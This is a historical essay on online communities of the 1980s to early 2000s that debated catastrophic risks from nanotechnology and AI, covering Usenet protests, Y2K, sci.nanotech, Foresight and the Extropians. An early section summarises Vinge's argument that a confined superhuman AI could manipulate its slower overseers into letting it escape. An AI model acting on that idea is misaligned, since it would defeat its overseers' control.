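# Online communities and public debate about the risks of AI and nanotechnology before 2005

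## The technologies, the fears and the online places where they were discussed

Between the mid-1980s and 2004, people on newsgroups, mailing lists and technology news sites argued about whether nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Neither technology existed in the form they feared, so they argued from designs, forecasts and analogies. For much of that time, the participants had networked computers when most of the public did not. Some of the ideas later reached newspapers and governments, but it is much less clear how much the online discussion itself influenced anyone outside it. Judging that influence requires knowing what the participants feared, how messages spread through their forums, and what successful online protests could achieve at the time.

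### Machines that build and machines that think

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the length of two to twenty atoms in a row. In most laboratories and companies, nanotechnology means controlling matter at scales of up to about 100 nanometres to make better materials, sensors and electronic devices. Molecular nanotechnology is a more ambitious proposal to build products atom by atom with molecular machines. The Foresight Institute's *An Overview of Nanotechnology*, a page by advocates of the proposal, traces it to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman and to *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book in which Eric Drexler popularised it. The advocates argue that such machines are possible because cells already run on molecular machines of protein and RNA. Biological molecules come together by self-assembly, and the advocates want to add positional control, which means putting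 a chosen molecule at a chosen spot. Some nanotechnology researchers strongly doubted that anyone could do this. When the United States set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, most of the money went to other work.

The proposal's central device is the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that could build many structures, including copies of itself. Assemblers would need to copy themselves to be useful, because a single machine too small to see could not make anything of ordinary size without many others. Self-copying is also the source of the fear of grey goo, a scenario in which the machines escape control and consume the living world.

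The fear about AI rests on a different runaway process. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers sometimes omit this condition. An extract in Gizmodo, for example, ends just before it. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* includes the condition and Good's next remark, that it was curious that the point was so seldom made outside science fiction.

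Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, used the term "Singularity" for the point at which intelligence greater than human comes into being, after which events are hard to predict. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first printed attempt at the idea. He set it out in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The paper carried a notice allowing anyone to copy the whole text. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come about through computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human mind.

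Vinge spent much of the paper arguing against easy safeguards. Drexler had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine and examine its results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being the prisoner, confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that made escape possible. He also doubted rules written into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted one, and competitors would build the unrestricted one. He thought laws would fail for a similar reason, since a country that banned the work would only ensure that somebody else got there first. If Vinge was right, there was little point in demanding a ban, though he allowed that people could still influence the conditions in which the runaway began.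 He also explained how he might be wrong. Brains might have so much more computing power than most researchers assumed that the hardware of 1992 was ten orders of magnitude short. In that case, designers might never automate enough of their own work for the runaway to start.

Later participants proposed two answers to this. Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed so that its goals stay beneficial to people as it improves itself. Relinquishment, proposed by the computer scientist Bill Joy, means that researchers voluntarily give up certain kinds of work because of the dangers. Vinge expected competition to defeat this approach. Many people in these debates were transhumanists, who believed that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence, so they tended to want the same machines that worried them.

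Grey goo and a hostile Singularity are both existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term that meaning in a 2002 paper, but the worry is much older. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 about machines that would displace people as the dominant beings on Earth. The definition also covers outcomes in which somebody survives. Vinge thought extinction was possible but might not be the scariest prospect. In one future he sketched, the nearest thing left to a human being is a mind with a single narrow job inside some larger system. Nobody could learn from a disaster of this size and try again, so those who took the risk seriously wanted action before any accident happened, even though it is harder to rouse the public without an accident to point to.

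### How a message travelled

A newsgroup was a public discussion forum on Usenet, a network of servers that copied messages to one another. A participant posted to the server at a university or company, which sent the message to neighbouring servers, and they passed it on in turn. Each server added its name to the top of the message, so the routes can still be traced. *Re: Lotus Marketplace* (Jewett, 1990), posted from the mathematics department at the University of Michigan, passed through a Hewlett-Packard machine and servers named "usc" and "rutgers" before it reached Toronto. Administrators decided which groups their own server would carry, but otherwise anyone with an account could post. By 1991, people could get an account without belonging to a university. Software Tool & Die, a Massachusetts company, offered access to over 1,700 Usenet topics for $5 a month plus $2 an hour. Its advertisement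 appeared on the same page as Garfinkel's *New Privacy Threats*, an April 1991 magazine column about a protest that Usenet had helped.

Jewett wrote in an open group. In a moderated group, a message went first to an editor and circulated only with a line marking the editor's approval. *Press Release of Lotus Decision on Household Database* (Forrette, 1991) has such a line. Steve Forrette sent the text to the telecommunications group, and the moderator published it as the second of seven messages in that day's digest. Moderation kept out abuse and repetition, but it also let one volunteer decide what everyone else in the group would read.

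A mailing list emailed each message to all its subscribers and nobody else. Von Rospach and Spafford (1990) explained the difference between mailing lists and newsgroups to newcomers in a directory of lists. People had to ask to join a mailing list, and the moderator could refuse. The two forms could overlap, as with Peter Neumann's digest on the dangers of computer systems, which went out both by email and as the newsgroup comp.risks. The issue Risks Digest (1999) gives two further addresses where readers could find back issues.

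Subscribers also copied texts manually from one list to another. In August 1998 *Wired* published Poulsen's *The Y2K Solution* (1998), a feature about people preparing for a computer collapse. The next month someone pasted it into an email, which a subscriber forwarded to the cypherpunks list, where people discussed cryptography and privacy. The same email, with the same date and time, reached the list a second time. Anyone who counts copies to measure how far an idea spread will therefore count some readers twice.

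Slashdot, a technology news site that started in 1997, published stories that readers submitted and editors selected. Readers commented underneath and scored one another's comments. Slashdot's *After 23 Years, IBM Sells Off Lotus Notes*, a late example of the format, shows a score beside the title of each comment. Readers could use the scores to filter what they saw, so they had a good deal of influence over which comments got noticed. Front-page stories also reached people who had never subscribed to anything about nanotechnology or AI.

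Only the discussions that someone saved can still be read today. Henry Spencer's archive at the University of Toronto's zoology department holds almost all Usenet messages from February 1981 to June 1991 and, according to Computer History Wiki's *Netnews archive*, supplied some or most of the first ten years of Google's collection. For later messages, people relied on a single company, DejaNews, and Gryn (1999) warned in *Old USENET / Netnews (pre-Dejanews) archives* that its disappearance would be a serious loss. Google Groups still displays old posts, including Computer underground Digest's *Cu Digest, #6.89* (1994), but takes no new ones from Usenet. The Internet Archive took down its copy of the Toronto collection in 2020 after legal demands to redact some messages, according to its *UTZOO Wiseman Usenet Archive*, though other copies remain online. Slashdot closes its old discussions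 to new comments but leaves them readable, as with *My Fake Job In Y2K Preparedness* (2024). Mailing lists have the patchiest record, since a list survives only if somebody saved it and felt free to publish it. People who read these discussions but never posted left almost no trace in any of the archives.

### Four stages of mobilisation

Mobilisation is the movement of people towards collective action, and it has four stages. The first is attention, when people learn that a danger may exist and think it worth their time. The second is shared opinion, when a good number of them agree about the danger and, at least roughly, about what should happen. The third is organisation, when some of them start to take on tasks together, through a committee, a fund or even a common form letter. The fourth is a public demand on those with the power to grant or refuse it, such as a company or a parliament.

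A busy archive is evidence of little more than attention inside a forum, while a petition with a named addressee shows that a movement reached the last stage, whether or not the petition succeeds. Movements do not always go through the stages in order, and people may share an opinion for years before they act on it. Laura Gurak and John Logie, who studied early online protests, borrow the phrase "mobilization exigency" for the event that gives an existing concern something to organise around. In their chapter of *Cyberactivism*, a privacy advocate compares the people in one such protest to "kindling waiting for a spark". Van Laer and Van Aelst caution in *Cyber-protest and civil society* that the internet's share in a protest is hard to establish, even when the protest clearly took place.

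Two disputes over ordinary computing show what online discussion could do. Each involved a specific date and gave ordinary people something to do before it. The debates over assemblers and superhuman machines mostly lacked these advantages. Vinge, for example, gave a 25-year range for the Singularity.

### Lotus MarketPlace, 1990–91

On 10 April 1990 the software company Lotus announced MarketPlace: Households, a marketing database on compact disc for Macintosh computers. It cost $695 and covered 120 million American consumers in 80 million households, using data from the credit agency Equifax. A business could type in a profile and print a mailing list. Garfinkel gave the example of a nursery looking for single-parent families within two miles of Main Street. Reason's *Secrets for Sale* gave the argument in favour of the product, that large companies already had this kind of information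 while small firms and charities did not. Privacy advocates objected to giving more organisations access to it. They also objected to putting the data on discs, because nobody could correct an error until Lotus pressed a new edition.

The online discussion began before the *Wall Street Journal* ran a story in late November, although Gurak and Logie describe the networks as "immediately abuzz" after it. On 19 November, Jewett replied to a discussion that was already at least three days old. Participants still disagreed about the remedy. John De Armond had proposed a ban on storing anyone's personal details in any database without explicit consent. Jewett asked whether that would cover the phone book on his own computer, and where anybody could draw the line.

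The most widely circulated message came from Larry Seiler, a computer professional in New England. He warned that Lotus was about to publish "a LOT of personal information about YOU" and asked readers to have their names removed while there was time and to pass the warning on. Others posted the company's address, the chief executive's email address and form letters. To take part, an ordinary person had only to tell Lotus to remove one name and then forward the message. The copying also spread mistakes, and Gurak and Logie found much of the material inaccurate or exaggerated. Seiler's complaint that Lotus would sell "rumors about our income" was more accurate than it sounds. Lotus insisted that it had left out actual income, but the discs carried estimates.

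Lotus and Equifax cancelled the product on 23 January 1991. Their press release and Seiler's letter both give March 1991 as the planned release date, while Gurak and Logie give the third quarter of 1990, possibly an earlier schedule. Jim Manzi, the chief executive of Lotus, said that the company had received more than 30,000 calls to its name removal service, a figure that the Macintosh newsletter TidBITS (1991) printed in an issue headed *VDT Law in San Francisco*. The number has since become the standard measure of the protest. It is the company's own count of calls and does not separate callers who had read a newsgroup from callers who had read the *Wall Street Journal*. In the Los Angeles Times' *Lotus and Equifax Dump Consumer Data Project* (1991), Manzi spoke of the "volume and tenor" of concerns from consumers across the country.

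Lotus also had business reasons to give in. Garfinkel reported that some customers had threatened to stop buying 1-2-3, the company's flagship product, and Manzi called MarketPlace "not part of our core business". He also dropped a companion database of seven million businesses, although it had been on sale since October. But other firms kept selling the same consumer data, and the independent data protection board that privacy experts wanted Congress to create remained a proposal.

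A later protest had at least as many supporters but failed against a harder target. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones and fax machines, with two government agencies holding the keys. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an advocacy group that had also opposed MarketPlace, circulated an electronic petition to the president and collected between 40,000 and 50,000 signatures. The protest was better organised than the one against Lotus, its facts were more accurate, and much of the computer industry supported it. The administration still adopted the standard in February 1994. Neither protest is good evidence of what the wider public thought. In *Trust and internet activism*, Gurak (2014) calls the Lotus case the earliest documented online protest and describes those who took part in such text-only forums as a small, elite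 group of computer users with similar values.

### Preparing for the year 2000

Many older programs stored the year as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. This fault, known as Y2K, had a fixed date, and there was no single company to petition about it. Worried people gathered in newsgroups, on community websites and on Time Bomb 2000, a web forum that shared its title with a book by the software author Ed Yourdon and his daughter. The Christian Science Monitor's *Y2K online* (1999) called the internet the source of the most extensive information on the subject.

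Some of the discussion was sober and technical. In February 1999, programmers in one newsgroup challenged a rumour that old systems would fail on 9 September because programs supposedly used 9/9/99 to mark the end of a file. Egan (1999) had often used such markers but had never heard of anyone choosing 9/9/99. The usual marker was 99/99/99, which cannot be a real date. Other predictions were far more extreme. Yourdon wrote in 1998 that New York and a dozen other cities would resemble Beirut in January 2000, a position he softened late in 1999.

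Forum posters mainly asked readers to buy things. The Christian Science Monitor's *Communities prepare for Y2K* reported one organiser's advice to store food and water for a couple of weeks, in line with Red Cross and federal guidelines. Yourdon recalled, in a post preserved in the online collection *On This Day Pre-Y2K* (2000), that some activists wanted a month's supply or three months'. Utne Reader's *Individual Preparation for Y2K* compared these preparations to fire insurance, which people buy without proof that their house will burn. The comparison was easy to accept because it needed no estimate of how likely the failure was, but it didn't help readers decide how much food to store.

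There was also a public demand over Y2K, though it was addressed to thousands of recipients. Utne Reader's *Y2K Afterword* urged readers to join a local group and insist that officials in every sector publish contingency plans. The Co-Intelligence Institute's *Favorite Y2K-breakthrough sites* described the Cassandra Project's website as a national meeting point for such groups. Utne Reader's *Y2K Task Force Credits Strength to Member Diversity* presented a task force formed by more than 50 citizens in Santa Cruz County, California, as a leader among these groups. Interest did not always last. The Los Angeles Times' *Y(awn)2K?* followed a shopkeeper whose weekly meetings drew up to 40 people in 1998 but about six by the following January, when he gave up.

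The federal government did some of what the activists wanted. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, led by John Koskinen, held "Community Conversations" at which residents could question local services about their repairs. The council's telephone line had taken more than 100,000 calls by mid-April 1999, according to a headline listed with its *Will Your Community Be Ready for the Year 2000?* (1999). Callers had not necessarily seen a forum, so the figure is a better measure of public attention than of the forums' reach. Officials also worried about too much alarm. In a report that Gallup quoted, a Senate committee complained both of sensationalists who fuelled rumours of massive failures and of corporations and countries that played down real problems.

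The date passed with few failures. In an interview on 18 January 2000 in the newsletter of the National Communications System, Koskinen said that the costly repairs of the previous two years had prevented massive disruption. The Senate committee titled its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted*. Companies and governments had made the repairs. Stuart Umpleby, who treated Y2K as a test case for social science, makes the smaller and more believable claim that the activists helped organisations and communities prepare.

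The quiet new year did little to settle the argument on Time Bomb 2000. On 2 January Yourdon still thought that things might deteriorate until some people were eating their stored food. A member signing as zygote wrote on 19 January, in a post that *On This Day Pre-Y2K* also reprints, that the money spent on the family's preparations had bought peace of mind and had not been ill advised. In the same collection, a sceptic called Ken complained that the "doomers" had had a head start of three to five years to build scenarios and write books, while people who were not concerned had little incentive to write about Y2K before the talk of a crisis had gathered full momentum. The archives of any forum that worried people built probably have the same imbalance.

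## Nanotechnology online, 1986–1996

Most participants in the first online discussions of nanotechnology both wanted the technology and feared it. Many had taken both attitudes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler expected molecular machines to bring cheap goods, medicine that could repair single cells and easy travel into space. He also devoted a chapter, "Engines of Destruction", to how the same machines could end life on Earth.

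### The argument of *Engines of Creation*

Drexler worked out how long an assembler would take to copy itself. He estimated that its parts, including a simple computer of about 100 million atoms, would total fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. At a million atoms a second, the assembler would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later technical survey, reprints his calculation.

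If each machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, ten hours is enough for 36 rounds of copying. Each copy also makes copies, so the number doubles every round and reaches 2 to the power of 36, or about 68 billion, after the last. If their atoms were all carbon, these machines would together weigh only a milligram or so. After about 18 hours, however, they would weigh a tonne, and before the end of the second day they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler pointed this out, and also that the bottle of chemicals in which he had imagined the first machine would run dry long before then. The arithmetic gives only the speed of the danger. Whether anything similar could happen outside a bottle depends on what the machines can use as material and fuel.

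Drexler thought that machines designed for the open air could overwhelm living things. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day could crowd out real plants, and tough artificial bacteria that ate almost anything could spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere in days. People who already discussed nanotechnology called this the grey goo problem. The machines need not be grey or gooey, but Drexler thought the name was useful because it emphasized that something could out-reproduce every living thing and still be worth less than a weed. He came to regret how others interpreted the passage. In a later comment in a scientific journal, he called the grey goo scenarios popular fantasies that had grown out of a few very different statements in his first book, and said that even those statements concerned ideas that were obsolete within a few years.

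He thought engineers could avoid this kind of accident by building assemblers that could not copy themselves, and by confining riskier experiments to tiny sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. Deliberate misuse worried him more. A government with assemblers could produce weapons as fast as the assemblers could copy themselves, and if machines did all the work, it would no longer need its people as soldiers or workers.

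A wall would not stop such weapons for long, so Drexler proposed active shields, nanomachines spread through the environment that would hunt dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. He admitted that this was harder than ordinary engineering, because the designers would have to prepare for an intelligent enemy as well as for nature. They would in effect have to run both sides of an arms race in the laboratory. He expected AI to help, because design systems that worked a million times faster than human engineers might produce a shield soon after the first assemblers were built. The plan assumed that the people in the lead wanted to defend themselves and not to attack.

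His case against a ban depended on the shields. Nobody would know quite what to ban, since chemists, biotechnologists and chip makers were all moving towards molecular machinery in pursuit of better drugs, smaller circuits and other goals. A country that stopped its own researchers would leave the lead to others, perhaps to less careful ones. A worldwide treaty would need inspectors who could find small laboratories anywhere, and a state that cheated undetected might gain power over all the states that had complied. So a ban would mainly hold back the people most likely to build defences. Vinge reached much the same conclusion about superhuman machines seven years later. But if nobody can build a shield in time, it does little good for careful people to develop the technology first, and even an imperfect ban that delayed it by a few decades starts to look attractive.

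Foresight International's review, *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, picked out the practical consequence, that people who cannot slow the change must get better at looking ahead. Drexler proposed two ways to do this. One was the fact forum, a hearing in which experts on opposite sides of a technical dispute would question one another and then state what they agreed on. The other, which he proposed several years before the World Wide Web existed, was linked electronic publishing, or hypertext. In print, a refutation appears months after the claim and often in a different journal, so many readers of the claim never see it. With links in both directions, they would see at once that somebody had answered the claim and could judge the answer for themselves. Drexler expected bad arguments to lose readers sooner in such a system.

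The book reached some scientists. The chemist Richard Smalley shared a Nobel prize in 1996 and later argued in print that assemblers were impossible. According to the Caltech magazine Engineering & Science (2005), he acknowledged that the book had drawn him into nanotechnology. His acknowledgement is evidence of a printed book's influence and has little to do with online networks.

### The Foresight Institute

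Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 to prepare people for nanotechnology. More than 70 of its senior associates, as its larger donors were called, met on 21 October 1994. Vetter (1994) described the meeting on the newsgroup sci.nanotech in *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering*. Drexler told the attendees that the institute was concentrating on what an "assured, useful, safe emergence" of nanotechnology would require. He also said that education and the internet would make nanotechnology come sooner, and that Foresight was working on both.

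People who took grey goo seriously wanted assemblers sooner, which follows from the book's case against a ban. Drexler told the meeting that he would prefer the United States to develop assemblers first, because the work would then probably start in universities and happen under reasonable controls. He said a race among several countries could be very risky. He gave two timelines that he called conservative, twenty years for anyone relying on nanotechnology and ten for anyone afraid that a competitor would get it first.

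James Bennett, who ran a sister organisation concerned with law and policy, said export controls had three main problems, "enforcement, enforcement, and enforcement". A few governments could keep a secret for a while if only they had it. He said only three countries knew how to separate plutonium, but about thirty knew how to build long-range missiles, so that secret was out. He argued that controls could therefore only delay the spread of a technology, and that strict controls also slowed down the country that imposed them, so that it made less use of the delay. This was the most developed policy discussion of the day, and its main recommendation was that governments keep controls on nanotechnology as light as possible.

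The other speakers mostly wanted help with building things. Vetter had started a firm to put small sums into research that led towards molecular manufacturing. Ted Kaehler had taken six weeks off from Apple to work at the institute and had set up two discussion groups. Ralph Merkle, who headed a nanotechnology project at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, urged everybody to make web pages and link them to one another. A parallel session on "personal action" covered what a person could do to advance the technology. Foresight had become organised, with money, regular meetings and a division of labour, but its members had not organised to demand protection from anyone.

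### Sci.nanotech

The newsgroup had close ties with the institute but ran from Rutgers University in New Jersey, where the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall moderated it and signed himself JoSH. It was busy by June 1989. In December 1990 it carried, with permission, a complete 1,554-line issue of the institute's newsletter, *FI Update # 10* (Foresight Institute, 1990). Anyone with a Usenet account could therefore read for free what the institute sent to its supporters.

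Most people who posted seem to have had a technical job or a university account. Dan Offutt worked at Philips Laboratories in New York State and Rob Jellinghaus (1992) at the software company Autodesk. Some exchanges were long. In January 1993 someone called Ian, who gave an address in biochemistry at the University of Bristol, wrote a 204-line message headed *Re: Surviving* (1993). Three days later Malcolm McMahon, of the computing service at Warwick, replied with 135 lines. Other threads were lighter. In February 1990 Hall started a discussion of an intelligent suit in a science fiction novel he had been rereading while he had the flu, and David McClure (1990), of a graphics company in California, joined in.

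People usually learned of sci.nanotech elsewhere online. Marshall (1993), in *INFO*, wrote from Glasgow that he had come across its name in a newsgroup on virtual worlds and did not know how to subscribe. In a message preserved by the MEMS Clearinghouse, an engineer who wanted a similar forum for micromachines counted 4,687 messages on sci.nanotech and called many of them "junk". He still supported the group, and suggested a second, moderated one for research. Apparently he either did not know that Hall already moderated sci.nanotech or thought that Hall let too much through.

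The best surviving argument about defence is *Intractability of active-shield testing* (Offutt, summer 1989). Offutt accepted Drexler's premise that AI designers might think a million times faster than people, but denied that this would produce shields in time, because faster thinking does not make testing faster. A car maker learns what is wrong with a model from years of complaints, accidents and repair bills, because the car meets conditions that nobody thought of simulating. A shield would be more complex than a car and would have to work in the whole natural environment. Testing it in the open against real replicators would mean that the disaster had already begun, and a test in a sealed greenhouse could miss a fatal flaw if the greenhouse left out some part of that environment. Offutt admitted that his argument had some weak points. For example, nobody knew how much small errors about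 the environment would matter, though he suspected that they mattered a great deal.

Nine days later, Offutt (1989) went further in *Swamping AI-based design with computational complexity*, comparing shield design to the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The program takes a few pages of code, but with a million cities, he wrote, it would keep an unimaginable number of supercomputers busy for more than a trillion years. Knowledge can shorten such a search, but nobody had the relevant knowledge. To learn how harmful replicators behave in the human body, somebody would have to infect people and watch, and evolution had needed billions of years of such experiments to produce the immune system. He concluded that the group should talk less about active shields and more about static barriers and sterilisation methods.

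Hall, the moderator, added his answer in square brackets at the foot of the message. He agreed that nobody could find the best possible shield, but replied that nobody can find the best possible move in chess either, and programs still play an acceptable game. Designing shields was "like the rest of life", without guarantees. This answers the travelling salesman argument, since a shield only has to be good enough. It does not answer Offutt's first argument, that a shield might have to work the first time, whereas people improve chess programs by letting them lose. Hall's modest standard of success is also hard to reconcile with a threat in which a single failure could be the last. Offutt had the better argument, because his case against the shields holds however fast the designers think, even if they are the runaway machines described by I. J. Good and Vinge.

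Others thought there was no threat to defend against. A dictionary of hackers' slang described *gray goo* as the simplest of the nanotechnology disasters, "easily refuted" by the energy that the machines would need and the scarcity of some elements. This argument is stronger for rock, which yields no energy when a machine takes it apart, than for forests and animals, which are full of carbon and burn. Settling the dispute required calculations, but in 2000, fourteen years after *Engines of Creation*, Robert Freitas could still present his paper *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* as the first attempt at a systematic, quantitative assessment.

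By February 1998, Porter was collecting web addresses about active shields and grey goo. The list, *Active shields / grey goo URLs* (1998), began with Drexler's chapter on the institute's site and included a message from the newsgroup's archive at Rutgers. Will Ware, a regular participant in these debates, told readers of Slashdot's *The Dangers of Nanotech* (2001) that such topics came up on sci.nanotech "with some frequency", and linked to threads from November 1996, March 1997 and the autumn of 1997. Much like Drexler in 1986, Ware thought the "good guys" should keep their defences ahead of everybody else's weapons, but he recognised that this left open who would choose the good guys and whether they would stay good.

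### The dispute with *Scientific American*

Neither the book nor the newsgroup had yet faced much outside criticism. In 1990 *Whole Earth Review* printed a technical attack, *Nanotechnology Critique*, by Simson Garfinkel, the journalist who would soon cover the Lotus protest. The introduction to it, preserved in Ars Electronica's *Critique of Nanotechnologie*, called the attack a relief, since public discussion had taken for granted that nanotechnology would arrive. Garfinkel wrote of a "Cult of Nanotechnology" and used chemists' objections to challenge its designs. Drexler replied in *Under Special Conditions, Chemistry Can Build Stable Nanostructures*. He addressed the points under numbered headings in what he called a hypertext style, which he and his colleagues could produce with real links six years later.

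In April 1996 *Scientific American* ran "Waiting for Breakthroughs", a six-page news story by Gary Stix, a staff writer who had attended the institute's fourth conference. The magazine's list of his articles still has the story's summary line about "nanoists" who expect global abundance. Complaints from readers gave a fair idea of the tone. Stix likened people at the conference to acolytes and Drexler to Mr Peabody, the learned dog of an American television cartoon. He cited a critical article by David Jones in *Nature*, and reported that many researchers who moved atoms in practice gave little weight to Drexler's theories. He ended with a long quotation from Richard Feynman on cargo cult science, Feynman's term for work that has the outward forms of science but lacks its substance.

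Merkle's reply, on the web by 19 March, went through the whole text of the story, though the magazine had put only two paragraphs online. *Foresight Debate with Scientific American*, the Foresight Institute's own chronicle, records what followed. On 5 April the magazine demanded that Foresight stop quoting the story on the web, and said that the proper way to comment was a letter to the editor. Foresight answered on 13 April that its quotations were fair use, the exception in American copyright law that lets critics quote what they criticise. John Rennie, the editor-in-chief, replied to the substance of the criticism on 10 May. By Foresight's hostile summary, he gave no technical arguments and said he could get some if he tried. Foresight published his letter with a rebuttal, and Merkle and Drexler each added another. In late May the magazine put a new article on its website, with links to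 nanotechnology research at Caltech, IBM and the Naval Research Laboratory.

The magazine did not issue a correction, although Foresight called this new article one and its website presents the affair as a victory. Foresight's own account says only that the article "amounts to" a correction. The article also linked to Stix's story, which the magazine had now put on its server in full. In August, after the article appeared, the editors wrote that readers of Foresight's critique would "find little in the way of specific cited errors". They did print four letters, three of them critical. Carl Feynman, a computer scientist, objected to the use of his father's words. Edward Reifman said that Stix had taken his remark at the conference out of context, and Drexler gave the web address of the critique. James Haw of Texas A&M University supported the magazine. In April 1997, an article on the magazine's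 website was much warmer towards nanotechnology, and described computer simulations of molecular gears at a NASA laboratory as evidence that such parts were plausible. The dates don't show whether the protest or the NASA work changed the magazine's tone.

Foresight had a strong complaint about Stix's methods. Carl Feynman, who had discussed nanotechnology with his father at length, wrote that his father would have found Stix's use of his idea of cargo cult science quite unreasonable. He argued that planning devices nobody has built is not cargo cult science, since by that standard astronautics before Sputnik would have qualified too. Stix himself had reported that the elder Feynman saw no physical law that ruled out such devices. Drexler had published *Nanosystems*, a technical book based on his doctoral work at MIT, in 1992, though the complaints give little indication that Stix had engaged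 with it. Don Klemencic made the point most sharply. He wrote that if the worst Stix could offer in six pages was that experimenters discounted the theory, then nobody had yet found a strong technical obstacle.

Stix was unfair to particular people, but his doubts about the timetable were sound. Experimenters' doubts are evidence, and he was right to report them. The burden of proof lay with those who expected assemblers, and their own statements show how far they had to go. David Forrest, a materials engineer, sent the editors a list of six kinds of control over atoms and molecules. He conceded that only the last, assemblers, did not yet exist, and thought it would take more than a decade. At the 1994 meeting, Kaehler had said that people could design Merkle's molecular bearings but not make them. Simulations like NASA's test whether a gear would hold together once it existed, not how to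 build it. It was also fair for Stix to cover the enthusiasm, because readers had to decide how far to trust forecasts from people who hoped so strongly that they would come true.

The protest against him resembled the one against MarketPlace but was smaller. Nine of the 17 letters that the Foresight Institute posted have the address of Merkle's reply in a header, so their writers probably emailed the editors directly from that web page. Several writers made specific requests. David Naegle and Mark Muhlestein asked the magazine to print the address of the critique, Kyle Cochran of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory proposed a series of "fact forums", a term Drexler had used in 1986, and a reader called Kim Gunnar wanted his subscription money back. Many of the writers were already involved in the field. Marc Arnold was a principal sponsor of the institute's $250,000 Feynman prize, James Von Ehr had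 helped to endow it, and Carl Feynman had helped to set its conditions. Hall, the moderator of sci.nanotech, had found his own work quoted in the story without his name. In its largest protest yet, ten years after "Engines of Destruction", the nanotechnology community was demanding that people take the technology seriously. Hardly anyone wrote about danger, and grey goo played no part in the protest.

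On the web, Merkle could answer at full length, quote each passage beside his answer, and link to the technical papers, none of which a letters page allowed. He published before the cover date of the issue, while the printed letters did not appear until August. Carl Feynman posted his letter on the newsgroup sci.nanotech on 6 April, with the remark "We'll see if they print it", four months before the magazine's readers saw it. An editor could no longer end a dispute by declining to print a letter, and Rennie's own reply appeared with his opponents' comments on it.

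The web still lacked the most important part of Drexler's scheme, links that could be followed in both directions. Someone who read Merkle's reply could find out about Stix's story, but someone who read only the story could not tell that there was a reply until the August issue printed its address. Some people tried to fix this with Crit, a tool that let users comment on any web page and read each other's comments. In a 1998 discussion headed *Re: NANO: Skeptical MIT Tech Review Interview*, one participant recommended using Crit to see how Merkle had answered another sceptical article, and a second complained that mainstream scientists did not see Usenet posts anyway. Crit ran on a single 180-megahertz Pentium, and people overseas found it very slow.

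## The Extropians mailing list, 1991–2002

Some people who argued about assemblers on sci.nanotech also belonged to the Extropians, a California transhumanist group with much stronger political views. Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index of the group's magazine, lists six articles by J. Storrs Hall, the newsgroup's moderator, and two by Ralph Merkle. The group's mailing list covered AI as well as nanotechnology, and in the late 1990s a few subscribers argued there about how humanity might die out.

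### Optimism as a principle

Max More, who founded the group, grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and changed his name to remind himself to keep improving. He studied at Oxford, moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy, and in 1988 started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Bell, a fellow graduate student who wrote as T. O. Morrow. They printed 50 copies of the first issue. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Extropians wanted to increase it, which in practice meant much longer lives, greater intelligence and expansion into space. Many signed up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

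More made optimism one of his formal principles and asked Extropians to shun "blind faith and stagnant pessimism". Another principle, "Spontaneous Order", was the belief that free people and markets organise themselves better than any government can. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, cites a poll of subscribers from early that year in which 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists. More than 80% were men and more than half were under 30. Hughes, a sociologist who wanted transhumanists to take up democratic politics, wrote that Extropians occasionally discussed possible catastrophes but "generally waved off" the danger as easy to fix or worth the reward.

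Extropians had read about the dangers. The core reading list in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* included *Engines of Creation*, and in the twelfth issue of *Extropy* Drexler and four others discussed automated police and defence systems. But people who distrusted all governments had few institutions they could ask for protection. Hughes also noted that the Singularity suited libertarians because it would arrive without collective action. An Extropian could prepare for it alone by keeping up with the latest technology.

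### A private list becomes public

The mailing list began in 1991, and More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute the next year. In 1995 the institute's office was an upstairs room in More's apartment. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who read the list. Hughes wrote in 2002 that the list and its regional and topical offshoots had attracted thousands of subscribers, most of whom had never met another Extropian.

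In the early years, subscribers had to pay and were not allowed to forward messages outside the list. By the middle of the decade, newcomers could read for 30 days before paying the annual fee. These rules limited the list's influence, since the warning about Lotus MarketPlace had spread mainly by forwarding. They also left a gap in the record. In August 1996 More had almost all of the messages from the first five years, mostly on floppy disks, and he and the economist Robin Hanson discussed how to get the authors' permission to publish them. Three years later, a subscriber mentioned that nobody had archived the early days, and Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. More replied that he still had practically everything.

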